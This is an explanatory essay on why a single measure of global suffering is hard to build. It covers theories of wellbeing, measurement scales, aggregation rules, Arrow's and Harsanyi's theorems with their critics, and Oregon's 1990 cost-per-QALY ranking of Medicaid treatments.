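# The difficulty of choosing one measure of global suffering

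## What a measure of suffering has to settle

A measure, or metric, of global suffering is a rule that gives each possible state of the world one number for how much suffering it contains, so that people can rank any two states. Health planners, economists, philosophers and charities have built or tried to build such metrics. Some cover only suffering, meaning bodily or mental experience that feels bad to the one who has it. Others cover welfare, which is how well or badly a life, or part of it, goes for the one who lives it.

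The demand for a single measure of suffering comes largely from people who want a limited budget to do as much good as possible. *Doing Good Badly?* (Plant, 2019), an Oxford thesis on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money and effort help most), starts from that aim. Preventing an early death for a few thousand pounds looks like an excellent use of money if only humans count. If the suffering of farmed animals also counts, Plant argues, the rescue is worth less and could plausibly be bad on balance, because most people eat meat and the person saved will usually go on to cause some of that suffering. Even someone who rejects this conclusion can see the difficulty, which is that the assessment of an ordinary medical charity depends on whether animals count.

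Anyone who builds a measure of suffering has to decide at least five things: whose welfare counts, what welfare is, how to measure it, how to compare one individual's welfare with another's, and how to combine the results into one number. That number doesn't show these decisions, so people who use it can easily mistake it for a purely factual measurement.

### Whose welfare, and what it consists in

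Philosophers call the first choice the question of moral status. Almost everyone grants full status to adult human beings of ordinary mental capacity, though societies have often denied it to foreigners and others they saw as outsiders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes. The dispute now is mostly about animals, and to a lesser extent about plants and ecosystems. One common test, which the book chapter *Moral Status* defends, is whether a being has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. A hen plausibly has interests, but a painting or a car does not.

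Anyone who builds a measure of suffering sets how much each group counts, even if they never consider the question. A ministry that counts only its own citizens gives everyone else a weight of zero, and a global total that leaves out hens does the same to hens.

The second choice is what makes a life go well or badly. Hedonists answer that only pleasure and pain do. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts, which makes it look easy to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that, if Bentham is right, an oyster's faint pleasure would add up to a better life than eighty rich human years if it lasted long enough. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted. This gives the human life lexical priority, meaning that no amount of the oyster's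 pleasure can outweigh it. The more famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without their knowing that a machine produced them. Hedonists have to say that plugging in would make the life go better, but most people recoil at the idea.

That reaction pushes some philosophers towards desire theories, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not write one in the machine. But it matters which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure, is free and creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. Addiction would give a person many more fulfilled desires without making their life better. Parfit's case leads naturally to a theory that counts only desires about one's life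 as a whole. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) points out that this theory seems to leave dogs with no welfare at all, since dogs have no views about how their lives are going overall. Choosing a theory of welfare can therefore partly determine whose suffering is counted.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics find this elitist and ask why these items are on the list and no others.

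The disagreement between theories of wellbeing often matters less in practice than one might fear, because someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on all of them. But the choice of theory determines what researchers ask. Hedonism requires reports of how people feel from moment to moment, while the whole-life desire theory requires a question about satisfaction with life. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, notes that a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises momentary happiness. A programme that makes people richer will therefore look better on a life satisfaction questionnaire than on one about momentary happiness, even though its effects on people are the same.

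### What the numbers permit

Economists turned to preferences, which people reveal when they choose, largely because pleasure and pain are hard to observe. A single choice shows that a person prefers one thing to another but not by how much, which limits how researchers can use the figures.

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation could be measured, and its members were still divided when they submitted their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the classic account of measurement scales, by suggesting that they had been arguing about what "measurement" meant. Measurement takes several forms, and it is useful to know how far one could change a set of numbers without losing information.

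An ordinal scale records only order. Geologists rank minerals by hardness, and any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. It makes sense to ask which mineral is in the middle, but averages are risky. If two patients in one ward rate their pain 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, and two in another ward rate theirs 2 and 3, the first ward has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabelling the five grades as 1, 4, 5, 5.5 and 6 preserves their order, but the first ward then averages 3.5 and the second 4.5.

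On a cardinal scale, such as Celsius, differences are also meaningful, so a step from 2 to 3 equals a step from 7 to 8. Replacing each value x with ax + b, where a is positive, preserves comparisons between differences and between averages but can change ratios. As Chang (2013) observes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F, and the apparent doubling disappears when the two readings are converted to Celsius (about −7 and −12).

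Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which is a cardinal scale whose zero means "none of it", as with length. Only the unit of such a scale can be changed, for example from feet to metres. Calling one famine twice as bad as another assumes that suffering can be measured on a ratio scale. Suffering has an obvious candidate for zero, but the zero for welfare is harder to set because it would have to be the neutral point, the level at which life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

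Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine routinely break these rules by averaging ordinal scores. The philosophy paper *On Measurement Scales* uses this habit to argue that the distinction between ordinal and cardinal scales is too blunt. Stevens was also fairly tolerant of the practice, since it often gives useful results and the error is small when the steps between scores are nearly equal. That is reasonable reassurance for a psychologist looking for a correlation, but less so for someone moving money from one group of patients to another because of a small difference in averages.

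Even a perfect cardinal scale for each person leaves the fourth choice open. If two people each report that their pain has fallen from 8 to 7, we can't tell from these figures whether the two steps are the same size, because each person may be using a different unit and zero point. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1935 that no empirical test could ever settle this. People still make such comparisons every day, and some are much easier than others. It is easier to judge which of two people is worse off, which only requires comparing levels, than to judge who would gain more from treatment, which requires comparing differences and being much more confident about what the numbers mean.

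### Three programmes

To isolate the fifth choice, suppose the other four have been settled. Suffering is measured on an agreed scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst possible), and a point means the same for everybody. A fund can afford one of three programmes for a population of 1,013 people. Programme A lowers 1,000 people from 10 to 9. Programme B lowers 12 people from 90 to 30. Programme C lowers the worst-off person from 100 to 60.

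| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reduction in suffering | 1,000 | 720 | 40 |
| People brought below 70 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Level of the worst-off person afterwards | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Programme A does best on the total, B on the number of people who escape severe suffering, and C on the position of the worst-off. The last figure for C is 90 because the twelve people B would have helped are now the worst-off. More data about the 1,013 people would not help, because the example already includes every fact about them.

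Each rule has an advantage and a drawback. Adding up counts everyone's gain, so a barely noticeable relief, repeated often enough, can outweigh the rescue of twelve people from near the top of the scale. Counting people below a line fits the view that severe suffering is what matters, but someone has to choose the line. If it is drawn at 95 instead of 70, C wins by one person to none. Under the rule that gives priority to the worst-off, usually associated with John Rawls, C would still win if B helped twelve million people instead of twelve.

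Of the three rules, the sum depends most on whether the scale is cardinal and how scores compare between people, which are also the hardest things to find out. Suppose the scores are merely ordinal. Then one may replace each score by its square divided by 100, which leaves the ends at 0 and 100 and everyone in the same order. The totals become 190 for A, 864 for B and 64 for C, so B now ranks first on the total as well. The results of the other two rules don't change, provided the line at 70 moves to 49. Or suppose the scale is cardinal but the comparison between people was a little off, and a point for the thousand mild sufferers is worth less than 0.72 of a point for the twelve. That alone would put B's total ahead of A's.

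### Less suffering or more welfare

The example used a scale that measures suffering but not joy. A fourth programme that delighted ten thousand people already at 0 would score nothing on it, though it might beat all the others on a scale of welfare.

Karl Popper suggested replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximise happiness" with "Minimize suffering". *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* contrasts him with classical utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick, who had treated happiness and suffering as morally symmetrical. In an overview of suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding use the term "strong negative utilitarianism" for the view of someone who is impartial and cares only about minimising suffering.

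The two aims differ most over life and death. A child who survives malaria may have sixty mostly good years with some illness and grief in them. Someone maximising welfare counts those years as a large gain. Someone minimising total suffering counts only the illness and grief, minus the suffering that the death itself would have caused. Taken to its extreme, the second aim seems to favour a painless end to all life, although its defenders dispute this. When R. N. Smart raised this kind of objection, Popper conceded that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were a criterion of right action, but he had never meant it as one. According to Toby Ord's essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper had intended it as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examined several ways of giving pain priority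 over pleasure and found none of them satisfactory as a basis for benevolence, though two versions based on preferences seemed worth pursuing.

Reducing suffering can still be a good goal, but a person who uses "suffering" and "welfare" interchangeably has two objectives, which will sometimes require opposite actions.

### No common unit, no ranking, or no knowledge

The discussion so far has placed every harm on one scale, but perhaps some do not fit. Two goods or harms are incommensurable when no common unit measures them both. Chang gives the example of pleasure and fairness, since nobody can sensibly say that fairness is worth 20 units more. Incommensurable things can sometimes still be compared, because a ranking needs only an order, not a common unit. A year of untreated cluster headaches is worse than a disappointing birthday, even if no unit covers both pain and disappointment.

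Incomparability is the stronger failure, in which neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Philosophers disagree about whether any real cases exist. They also use different terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for what this report calls "incomparable". Chang also insists that a comparison is always in some respect, so two careers might be incomparable for wellbeing but comparable for financial security.

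Both conditions differ from not knowing. Nobody knows which of two unsurveyed districts has more chronic pain, but there may well be an answer, and a survey might find it. Some philosophers think all apparent incomparability is like this, and that a true ranking exists but is hard to discover. Others attribute it to vagueness and think it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

The reason two outcomes are hard to compare matters because different reasons call for different remedies. Ignorance calls for research. A missing unit may require only a ranked list instead of a sum. If the outcomes are incomparable, no pair of numbers is correct, but a metric still assigns them numbers. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so assigning a number to every outcome assumes that all outcomes can be compared.

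Eight attempts at measurement test these choices. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi tests whether a few modest-looking assumptions commit people to adding up welfare. Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments tests whether the public can accept the order a formula produces. The disability-adjusted life year, a unit for healthy life lost to illness or early death, tests how well lost health can stand in for suffering, especially extreme suffering. The wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, tests whether a single unit can compare therapy for the living with bed nets that prevent deaths. Hours of pain in farmed animals test comparison across species, and rules for populations of different sizes test what happens to a total or an average when a choice affects who will exist. The United Nations' search for a successor to GDP tests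 whether governments can agree on one number, and a large funder's budget tests whether an organisation can use one number to decide how to give away a great deal of money.

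## Harsanyi's argument that social welfare is a sum

Before the 1930s, economists who judged policies mostly followed Bentham and added up everybody's utility, a number that stands for how good an outcome is for someone. Robbins then persuaded much of the profession that no test can compare one person's satisfactions with another's, because people can look into only their own minds and nothing they buy or choose reveals whose satisfaction is greater. Without such comparisons, economists had no common unit in which to add different people's utilities.

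An article on Mises Wire, a libertarian site, points out that Robbins did not dismiss comparisons of utility between people as meaningless. Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprint of a comment from 1938, called the practical implications of his dispute with a fellow economist "very slender". His readers nevertheless took him to have dismissed such comparisons. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his Nobel lecture, describes how the "new welfare economics" of the 1940s came to recognise only Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit somebody and harm nobody. This criterion is hard to object to, but it is nearly useless for dividing a budget. None of the three programmes in the previous section is a Pareto improvement on another, because each helps people whom the others leave out.

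### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked what a society could do with the information that Robbins's critique had left it, namely each person's own ranking of the options. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one social ranking, and he wanted the rule to meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
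- If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two, not on what they think of some third option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. Majority voting, for example, fails the first condition. Suppose three people must divide £100, and each wants as much as possible. A split of 60, 40 and 0 loses to a split of 0, 60 and 40 by two votes to one. That split loses by the same margin to 40, 0 and 60, which loses by the same margin to the first split. Sen remarks that majority rule is especially prone to such cycles when the question is who gets what. Most questions about relieving suffering are essentially about that.

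The theorem holds because rankings contain so little information. Suppose that Ana, who has just had surgery, wants morphine, while Ben wants a second blanket, and the ward can provide only one of the two. For a rule that uses only rankings, the inputs are that Ana prefers morphine to the blanket and that Ben prefers the blanket to morphine. These inputs would be the same if Ana were slightly sore and Ben were freezing to death.

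### What comparisons make possible

Sen thought Arrow had asked for a judgement but excluded the information needed to make it. He let the rule use a number for each person's welfare in each outcome, then examined what follows from different assumptions about which comparisons between those numbers are meaningful.

Giving each person a cardinal scale doesn't help on its own. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that the strength of Ana's preference for morphine over the blanket can be measured only relative to a third option. Under Arrow's third condition, the rule can't depend on third options. Comparisons between people do help, and the kind of comparison largely determines the rule.

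| What one can compare between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with or without a cardinal scale for each person | Dictatorship |
| Levels (who is worse off) | Follow the person at one fixed position, such as the worst-off |
| Units (who gains more) | A weighted sum of utilities |

These results assume Arrow's conditions, adapted to numerical measures of welfare. The result for comparable levels also assumes that everyone is treated alike. If worse-off people must also count for at least as much as better-off ones, only the worst-off rule remains. If units are comparable, treating everyone alike makes the weights equal, which gives the ordinary utilitarian sum.

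Even if both levels and units of utility can be compared between people, a society's choice of rules is limited. Roberts imagines a rule for two people on which utilities of 10 and 10 are as good as 8 and 14. If only comparisons of levels and units are meaningful, doubling each utility's distance from 10 cannot change the ranking, so 10 and 10 must also be as good as 6 and 18. The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also cannot treat a society in which everyone is destitute differently from one in which everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to every utility changes no comparison.

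### The theorem of 1955

Sen's approach allows anyone who can compare units of welfare to add them up. John Harsanyi had already offered a reason to think that social welfare must be a sum. His argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), starts from choices under risk.

Someone satisfies expected utility theory if they rank gambles as though they gave every outcome a number and compared the gambles' probability-weighted averages. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms ranks gambles this way. The ranking must be complete and free of cycles. A small enough change in the probabilities must not overturn a strict preference, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two they prefer (the independence axiom).

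The numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose Ben ranks full recovery above a limp and a limp above paralysis. If recovery is assigned 1 and paralysis 0, the number for a limp is the chance of recovery at which he is indifferent between a certain limp and a gamble on recovery or paralysis. If that chance is 90%, the limp gets 0.9. This scale is cardinal. Only its zero and unit are arbitrary, so the step from paralysis to a limp is nine times the step from a limp to recovery whichever two starting numbers are used.

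Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population and has three premises. Each individual's ranking of gambles satisfies expected utility theory, and so does society's. The remaining premise is about unanimity: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society. It follows that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum,

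W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in outcome x and every weight aᵢ is positive.

Nothing in the premises mentions addition, so it is worth seeing where it comes from. Suppose a hospital can treat both Ana and Ben, only one of them, or neither, and each cares only about their own treatment. In a joint toss, heads means that both receive treatment and tails that neither does. In a split toss, heads means treatment for Ana alone and tails treatment for Ben alone. Either way each patient has a one in two chance, so both patients are indifferent between the tosses, and by unanimity society must be too. Because society also satisfies expected utility theory, the value of a toss is the average of its two outcomes:

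½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(Ana) + ½W(Ben).

If W(neither) is set at zero, W(both) = W(Ana) + W(Ben). The general proof applies the same idea to all gambles at once. Unanimity means that a gamble's value to society can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Expected utility theory means that this value must be the average of the values of the gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities (plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking) meets both conditions.

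Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will favour the joint toss, because it leaves Ana and Ben equally well off whatever happens, while the split toss guarantees that one suffers and the other does not. Neither patient has any reason to share this preference, so the egalitarian has a principled ground for rejecting the unanimity premise, as Greaves acknowledges in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi would have been unmoved. In a passage that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* quotes, he contrasted the evaluations of individuals with the interests of "a superindividual state", and he thought only the individuals' evaluations should count.

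### The missing weights

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Suppose the hospital can open either a pain clinic, which would do more for Ana, or a physiotherapy ward, which would do more for Ben. If it opened neither, Ana and Ben would both be at 0.

| | Clinic | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 8 | 3 |
| Ben's utility | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Total with Ben's numbers multiplied by ten | 28 | 53 |

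The clinic has the higher total on the original numbers, but the ward does, by a wide margin, once Ben's numbers are multiplied by ten. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences. On the original scale, Ben is indifferent between the certainty of the clinic and a 40% chance of the ward (with nothing otherwise), because 2 is 40% of 5. He is also indifferent on the new scale, because 20 is 40% of 50. No choice Ben could make between gambles would show which scale to use.

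One can write Harsanyi's result as an unweighted sum only by choosing each person's scale to suit, which hides the weights in the scales. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on most points, accepts this criticism and says Harsanyi established weighted utilitarianism at most. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, also describes the results as "weighted utilitarian".

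Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer who must choose between societies without knowing which member they will be, and has an equal chance of being each. If the observer satisfies expected utility theory, they will rank societies by the average utility of the members, which for a fixed population gives the same ranking as the sum. The observer would choose a society with utilities of 10 and 2 over one with 5 and 5, because the first has an average of 6 and the second an average of 5. John Rawls later used a similar device, but he thought that people in such a position would choose the society whose worst-off member does best, which here is the second.

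*Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi believed the equal chance made any further ethical postulate unnecessary. But an equal chance of being Ana or Ben fixes only the probabilities and leaves the units open, so the observer still has to judge whether being Ana with her pain is worse than being Ben with his, and by how much. Observers who judge this differently arrive at different sums. Mongin (1994) quotes Harsanyi's view that the observer argument is philosophically more informative about morality, while the 1955 theorem has the advantage of weaker, "almost trivial" assumptions.

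So Harsanyi needed an answer to Robbins, and he gave one in a dictionary entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008). Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert usually has some idea which friend would enjoy it most. People differ in what they enjoy because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew the psychological laws that connect these causes to satisfaction, we could work out how anybody would feel in anybody's position. We know little about those laws and will make mistakes, particularly about people from other cultures, but judgements can often be mistaken and still be meaningful. Harsanyi thought that few cases were really intractable, and gave the example of whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

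This is a good reply to the claim that comparisons are meaningless, but it is less helpful to a planner choosing between the clinic and the ward. The ward is the better choice if one of Ben's units counts for more than about 1.67 of Ana's. Knowing that people generally resemble one another isn't enough to tell whether it does, though surveys now provide some evidence on how similarly people use rating scales.

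Others have proposed explicit ways to fix the unit. The zero-one rule assigns 1 to each person's best possible outcome and 0 to their worst. If Ana's range runs from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 5, the clinic scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and the ward 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the ward now has the higher total. Weintraub reports in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Daniel Hausman argued that this rule is the only way to compare preferences and that it is unfair, and concluded that welfare cannot consist in satisfying preferences. Weintraub disputes that it is the only way. The rule is odd for a measure of suffering because it gives someone whose worst prospect is years of agony the same range as someone whose worst prospect is boredom.

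In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng prefers a unit that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth: the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. If every such increase counts the same, researchers could at least look for the unit in experiments. But people who draw finer distinctions among their own feelings would then count for more, and it isn't obvious that they feel more.

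### A fair toss

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society's ranking should not satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose the hospital has only one treatment, and society is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben. Tossing a coin to decide who gets it is then a gamble between two equally good outcomes, so the independence axiom implies that the toss is exactly as good as simply giving the treatment to Ana. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a chance. If he was right, society's ranking violates the axiom, and a premise of Harsanyi's theorem is false.

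A utilitarian can say that lotteries are valuable for their effects, such as preventing favouritism. John Broome replies instead that Ben going untreated after a fair toss is a different outcome from Ben going untreated because someone picked Ana, since only in the second case has someone treated Ben unfairly. Diamond's toss is then not a gamble between the outcomes he compared it with, so preferring it doesn't violate the axiom. Broome also regards unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, so it can count in Ben's own utility, and the preference is consistent with the unanimity premise as well.

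Redescribing outcomes in this way could rescue the axiom from any counterexample. Broome guards against this by distinguishing two outcomes only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Redescription also creates a technical problem, because Harsanyi's theorem requires society to rank every gamble over the outcomes. One such gamble yields "Ana receives treatment after a fair toss" with certainty, and it is hard to know what that gamble would be.

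Broome's reply seems persuasive to me as a defence of summing welfare, but it does not apply to a metric that covers only suffering. If Ben never learns how the hospital decided, his pain is the same either way, so there is no further suffering to measure.

### Do gambles measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on the weights. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, but a utilitarian wants to add up welfare, and Sen and Weymark questioned whether the two scales should match.

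Suppose welfare has its own cardinal scale, and that Ana and Ben are both cautious, so that the utility each reveals in gambles is the square root of their welfare. Each would be indifferent between a certain 25 and a coin toss between 0 and 100, because both options have an expected utility of 5. Compare an outcome where Ana has 100 and Ben has 0 with one where both have 36. Total welfare is higher in the unequal outcome (100 against 72), but the sum of Harsanyi's utilities is higher in the equal one (12 against 10). If people are like this, Harsanyi's premises count against utilitarianism, because utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total welfare.

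Arrow and Rawls had similarly objected that such utilities merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi never quite engaged with Sen's version. He thought that anyone who ranks policies by a sum of these utilities but declines to call them welfare is a utilitarian engaged in a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Ng (1999) answered the objection directly, arguing that the two kinds of utility are the same, apart from a zero point that makes no difference when the population is fixed.

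Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but their use of the word did not settle how much better. Similarly, whether one cubic parcel is "twice as big" as another depends on whether "big" refers to edge length or volume. On this view, there was no independent scale that Harsanyi could have misrepresented, so he was entitled to make the term precise by tying it to gambles. Broome also doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative.

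This defence is plausible for whole lives but less so for pain, because hedonists hold that a migraine's intensity doesn't depend on what risks a person would take to avoid it. If Greaves is right, the defence also creates a problem for anyone who wants a metric, because the choice between (100, 0) and (36, 36) then depends partly on which definition of welfare people adopt.

### Giving up the complete ranking

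Expected utility theory includes completeness, so Harsanyi assumed from the start that society can rank every pair of gambles. He proved what form a single metric must take if one exists. Someone can accept all his reasoning and still doubt that there is such a metric.

Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon proved a version of the theorem in 2015 that drops completeness for both individuals and society. Roughly, a set of utilitarian sums replaces the single sum, and one option is better than another only if it is better on every sum in the set. If one of Ben's units can reasonably count for anywhere from 1 to 1.5 of Ana's, the clinic is better than the ward at every weight in that range. If the range is 1 to 10, the clinic is better at some weights and the ward at others, so society has no ranking of the two.

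Sen had reached a similar position through what he called partial comparability. Nobody needs an exact exchange rate between minds to know that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Sen took this to show that rough comparisons will often be enough. They are enough for Nero because the case is so lopsided, but a funder choosing between two good programmes is usually comparing options that are much closer. (What to do when the ranking gives out is a separate question about choice.)

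In 2020, David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas went further, with theorems that keep much of Harsanyi's utilitarianism, including its indifference to equality, without requiring any of the standard expected utility axioms. They start from a single ranking of what can happen to an individual. This ranking already includes comparisons between people, which Robbins would have rejected.

### Ethics without numbers

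The table of rules above relies on Sen's requirement that a rule give the same verdict on two sets of numbers that differ only in their units. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, objects that doubling everybody's numbers could represent either a change of unit or a real doubling of everybody's welfare, and a real doubling might matter to the verdict. Nebel therefore drops the numbers and applies the rule directly to levels of welfare, which have no units.

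Some of the impossibilities then disappear. Pick a level of welfare, rank outcomes by how many people are above it, and break ties in favour of the worst-off. This needs only comparisons of levels, much as a collector can decide to keep only minerals above a certain hardness. A variant even escapes Arrow's theorem without comparing people at all, by giving each person a threshold of their own and counting how many are above theirs. (It breaks ties by following one person's interests, so it is hardly attractive, but it is not a dictatorship.)

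Nebel also constructs a sum in Harsanyi's spirit. It divides each person's gain or loss by a benchmark change in welfare chosen for that person, then adds the results. This doesn't require judging whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's. Nebel acknowledges that rules of this kind single out particular levels or changes as special, and that theories which avoid doing so are simpler. He replies that simplicity is only one consideration, and that the correct ranking of outcomes need not be one that we can know. But a hospital choosing between a clinic and a ward would still need a way to set the benchmarks, which determine how much each person's gain or loss counts, just as Harsanyi's missing weights would.

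## Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments

Oregon's health officials had to compare the benefits that well over a thousand treatments gave to different people. In 1987 the state stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Medicaid then refused a bone marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, who died that December. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes how the case helped push John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, to act. Kitzhaber argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. The resulting plan would insure everyone below the poverty line and meet the cost by covering fewer treatments.

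A 1989 law assigned the ranking of treatments to a Health Services Commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four members who represented consumers and purchasers of care. The legislature would fund treatments from the top of the list until the money ran out. It could change how far down the list funding reached, but it could not reorder the list.

### Dollars per healthy year

The Commission's first attempt scored each treatment by the formula

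cost ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts).

The bottom of the fraction is a number of quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. Treatments with the lowest cost per QALY went to the top of the list. Doctors estimated how patients would fare with and without each treatment, and a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians helped to value the resulting states of health, with 0 for dead and 1 for healthy. According to Baker's lecture notes on the episode, *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* (1999), a year of chronic pain, stiffness, weakness or numbness counted as 0.747 of a healthy year. The scale allowed for states worse than death, but none of the survey values fell below zero, so a year of suffering, however bad, never counted for more than the loss of that year.

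The draft list appeared in May 1990. In a 1991 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), the physician David Hadorn pointed out that it ranked capping a broken tooth next to surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and the woman can bleed to death.

| | Tooth cap | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $38 | $4,015 |
| Gain in quality of life | 0.08 | 0.71 |
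| Years the gain lasts | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs gained | 0.32 | 34.08 |
| Cost per QALY | $118.75 | $117.81 |

Hadorn reported that the cap ranked just above the surgery. By these figures it ranks just below, by less than a dollar. Rounding probably explains the discrepancy, since a gain of 0.081 instead of 0.08 would lower the cap's figure to $117.28. Baker says only that caps ranked "nearly as high as" the surgery, and gives $122 for removing an inflamed appendix. That would rank appendix removal below tooth caps, which fits the common complaint that Oregon might have paid for caps and let people die of appendicitis.

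The state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation and have $25 left over. The caps would yield 33.6 QALYs in total, almost as many as the operation.

The Commission dropped the list. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the Oregon plan, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the ranking conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. Cheap and effective treatments for unimportant conditions, such as teeth made crooked by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. The Commission concluded that its formula measured the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. This complaint is slightly odd, since the gain in quality of life was meant to measure that importance.

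### Why the ranking looked wrong

David Eddy, a physician who worked on cost-effectiveness, defended the method in JAMA. He argued that many critics had ignored price by comparing one tooth with one operation, when the same money would treat 105 teeth. He also argued that if people already know the right order, they don't need an analysis to find it. Eddy attributed much of the failure to bad inputs. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter in reply, lists errors in the cost data and imprecise definitions of the health states among those inputs.

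Small gains are especially sensitive to such errors. If the true gain from a tooth cap were 0.04 instead of 0.08, its cost per QALY would double. An error of the same size in the figure for the surgery would change its cost per QALY by only 6%. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the 1990 list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found a rank correlation of −0.08, which is almost no relation. The list the public rejected was therefore not a good ranking by cost-effectiveness. The 1991 list, which the Commission made after abandoning the formula, had a correlation of +0.39.

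Even so, the result could have looked worse if Oregon had discounted future benefits, as economists usually do. With a discount rate of 5% a year, which Eddy used in a study of cervical screening, the cap would have cost about $134 per QALY and the surgery about $313, putting the cap well ahead. The surgery fares worse because most of its benefit comes decades later.

Hadorn instead pointed to the duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger when an effective treatment exists. Philosophers call this the rule of rescue, and people don't feel it towards someone with a broken tooth. Eddy thought the analysis could account for it by counting "vicarious utility", the satisfaction other people get from knowing that patients in danger receive care. Surveys could in principle measure this, though Baker thinks the questions would be even harder to answer than the original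 ones. A worse problem is that a patient's priority would then depend on how much strangers cared, so a photogenic child could outrank an unpopular adult with the same disease.

Another possible objection is that small benefits should not be added across people at all. This is easy to confuse with the other two objections, but it can be distinguished from them. Suppose the operation were replaced by a prevention programme that would save one woman whom nobody could identify, even afterwards. Anyone who still objected to ranking the tooth caps higher would not be relying on the rule of rescue.

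Suppose 105 women each have a broken tooth and a 1 in 105 chance of an ectopic pregnancy, and the state can either cap every tooth or pay for the one operation. On the Commission's figures, each woman should be nearly indifferent, since a cap is worth 0.32 QALYs to her and coverage for the operation is worth 34.08 ÷ 105, or about 0.325. If the women would overwhelmingly choose the coverage, as seems likely, the figure of 0.08 is too high by their own judgment, and better measurement would correct it without anyone having to weigh one woman against another. But suppose the corrected figures make a million caps equal to one operation, and every woman accepts that as a gamble for herself. Someone who still refuses to cap a million teeth while one woman dies is objecting to aggregation rather than to bad data.

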